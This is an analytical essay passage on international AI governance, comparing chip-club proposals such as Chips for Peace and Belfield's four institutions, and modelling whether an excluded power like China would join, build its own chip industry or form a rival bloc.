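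These cases suggest that a regime of mutual restraint has to include the main rival early, while a group that provides a service or denies technology to an enemy can work without one. They don't prove that including a rival makes a regime work, because rivals tend to join when they already want what the regime offers. The Soviet Union, for example, had its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany.

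The precedents also suggest protecting the first members of an AI agreement by delaying its start until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol didn't take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. A similar threshold based on computing power would be a mistake, since the United States could meet it alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule would work better, because it named the powers whose ratification was essential. An agreement to pace AI could require ratification by both the United States and China before it takes effect, though either could then block it by not ratifying.

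### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states to govern AI. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the club, and most states willing to accept three commitments could join.

First, each member would regulate frontier AI at home according to common safety standards. Second, the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cash, training, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. Third, members would use export controls and tight security to keep high-risk systems from outsiders. An international body would inspect members, who would also review one another. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models.

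The second commitment gives poorer countries a reason to join and compensates them for accepting restrictions. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the commitment, because many are disappointed with what earlier schemes delivered. Nordhaus leaves such payments out of his model because they can make a coalition unstable. In his example, three regions share a gain of 300, and a majority can decide how to divide it. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by agreeing on a different one. If each region gets 100, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80.

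The Montreal fund avoided much of this problem by paying the extra costs of complying instead of dividing up the total gain. An AI club could do the same by paying for a country's inspectors and testing laboratories. Giving countries chips or model weights is riskier, as O'Keefe recognises, because a country could leave the club and keep them. The club could reduce this risk by providing remote access to models, since it could switch that access off. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly because this would reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power.

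O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. He warns that if China's effort to build its own chip industry succeeds, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". His club can therefore start without China but may need to admit it later. He also thinks the club would work best while private companies build most frontier AI, because governments may be less willing to regulate their own military projects.

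### Four institutions with different members

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) divides the work among four institutions, so that a country can take part in some and not others.

| Institution | Task | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Check training runs above about 10²⁶ operations | Each country with frontier developers |
| International AI Agency | Set common standards and check compliance | Probably American allies, without China |
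| Secure Chips Agreement | Supply large numbers of advanced chips only to states that meet the standards | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
| Allied project | Train frontier models | The United States, democratic allies and their companies |

The Secure Chips Agreement would give the other institutions much of their power. Belfield thinks it needs the active participation of only a few producing states, because everyone else would have to meet the agency's safety standards to keep buying chips. The agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from six companies. Members would then record who was responsible for each chip and carry out random audits. Later chips might contain features that revealed their location or stopped them from working without authorisation. Members would make sales depend on the safety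 standards only after these steps.

This design separates the states that decide who is safe from the states that hold the chips. A Brazilian inspector could help judge whether a country met the standards even though Brazil makes no advanced chips. Outsiders would also have less reason to see the rules as an excuse for protecting American companies.

The plan has a gap concerning China. Belfield says the agreement would give China a path to buying advanced chips again, but he also expects the agency to exclude China, at least at first, because of rivalry and fears of espionage. If only members could earn the agency's approval, China could not use that path while excluded. To keep the path open, the agency would have to either inspect and approve non-members or admit China without giving it access to everything members share.

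The allied project could eventually be the only buyer of the newest chips, so companies would have to join it to work at the frontier. It would resemble the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States leads. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies able to object or withdraw. He would exclude China but might share advance risk assessments of training runs with it.

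Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear institutions they are modeled on did. After the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded, countries took 13 years to settle on a model agreement for comprehensive inspections. An AI club that grew that slowly would do little to pace AI development over the next few years, although it might still help enforce a long halt.

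### The excluded power's choice

A major power outside a chip club can join on the members' terms, build its own supply chain or form a rival bloc. Joining gives it chips sooner, but it has to accept limits and inspections, and it could lose access later. Building its own supply chain takes longer but leaves it free to do as it likes.

Suppose imported chips are worth *a* per year to the outsider, and accepting the club's conditions costs it *c* per year. Building its own supply chain would cost *K* and take *T* years, during which it would get no new chips. Over *H* years, joining is worth (*a* − *c*)*H* and building is worth *a*(*H* − *T*) − *K*. Joining is better if *cH* < *aT* + *K*, meaning the conditions cost less than construction plus the value of the chips the outsider would go without while building.

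The table uses invented values of 10 for a, 4 for c, 5 for T and 20 for K, and then changes them.

| Situation | Joining is better over periods shorter than |
|---|---|
| The original values | 17.5 years |
| Partners pay half the construction cost | 15 years |
| A partner's machines cut the delay to three years | 12.5 years |
| The outsider expects only 70 per cent of the promised chips | 10 years |
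| The industry is partly built, with T at 2 and K at 8 | 7 years |

A club therefore has the best chance of attracting a rival before the rival has built its own industry. An offer made ten years later will be worth much less. The rival also has to believe that the club will keep its promises, which the Chinese government might reasonably doubt after several years of changing American export rules.

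Whether a state joins depends as much on the club's conditions as on the chips it offers. If the club required only safety tests, members might give up little, and joining could be attractive for a long time. A halt would require them to give up much more, especially a government that thought it could win the race. A state that stayed out could also catch up while members were halted. But in a trust dilemma, where the state prefers mutual restraint to a race, it might accept a halt even without the chips.

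A power can join the club and still build its own chip factories. China would be foolish to close its factories in return for access to chips that a future American president could end. Once those factories could meet its needs, the threat of a cut-off would lose its force, and only the benefits of mutual restraint would keep China in the club. Before then, the club would have to develop inspections that both sides valued for their own sake.

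Nordhaus's model contains only one club, so it can't show when an outsider would do better to form another. A rival bloc makes most sense for a power that has something useful to offer and can find enough countries that dislike the first club's terms. In the table, a partner with the right machines is more valuable than partners who share the cost. China's World AI Cooperation Organization may bring China customers and diplomatic support, but no member state can supply what ASML or TSMC does. The bloc could help China most by drawing a major supplier, such as South Korea, away from the American side.

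China is already building its own industry and gathering partners. It also held back from buying the H200s that the United States offered, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a chip club with better terms, because that offer was for older chips, with no long-term guarantee and no say in the rules.

Belfield says a power that can't win the race could accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or, more dangerously, threaten escalation, such as sanctions, cyberattacks, or strikes. He thinks a joint project would be less threatening than an American one, because Washington couldn't easily persuade several governments and companies to support a surprise attack in secret. But this would give rivals only limited reassurance if, as he expects, Washington had the final say.

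### Published terms or shared ideology

A club defined by ideology would exclude China, the state that most needs to be in it. If members must be democracies, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up power to qualify, and it would not do that for any supply of chips. China could then only build AI outside the club, organise a rival bloc or threaten the members. If the club required only inspections and limits on training, China could accept the terms without changing its political system.

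An ideological club still has advantages, since its members can share intelligence more freely and may trust each other's inspections. They also don't want their chips to strengthen a hostile army or help a dictatorship monitor its citizens, and a Chinese government could use chips for both while obeying every safety rule. A club with open terms would have to accept some of that risk or limit how many chips it supplied. Amodei's plan falls between the two because it sets standards for entry, but those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression.

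Published admission terms are not enough if existing members can ignore them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits new members by consensus, and since 2016 China has led the opposition to India's application. Under the same rule, a single member of an AI coalition could keep out a country that had met every condition. It would be safer to make admission automatic after a successful inspection, unless a large majority of members objected.

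In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, and a large middle group (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Poland, a democracy and NATO member, was in the middle group. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before it took effect. A country can plan more easily around a standard it knows how to meet than around a list that another government may rewrite.

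The Montreal Protocol had a more flexible rule, which let members trade with a non-member that could show it was complying in full. Taiwan couldn't join but followed the limits anyway. If a chip agreement had a similar clause, its members could supply China in return for verified restraint before they had agreed on whether to admit it. The United States would have to accept that a rival could earn the right to buy the best American chips, and China would have to let inspectors into its data centres.
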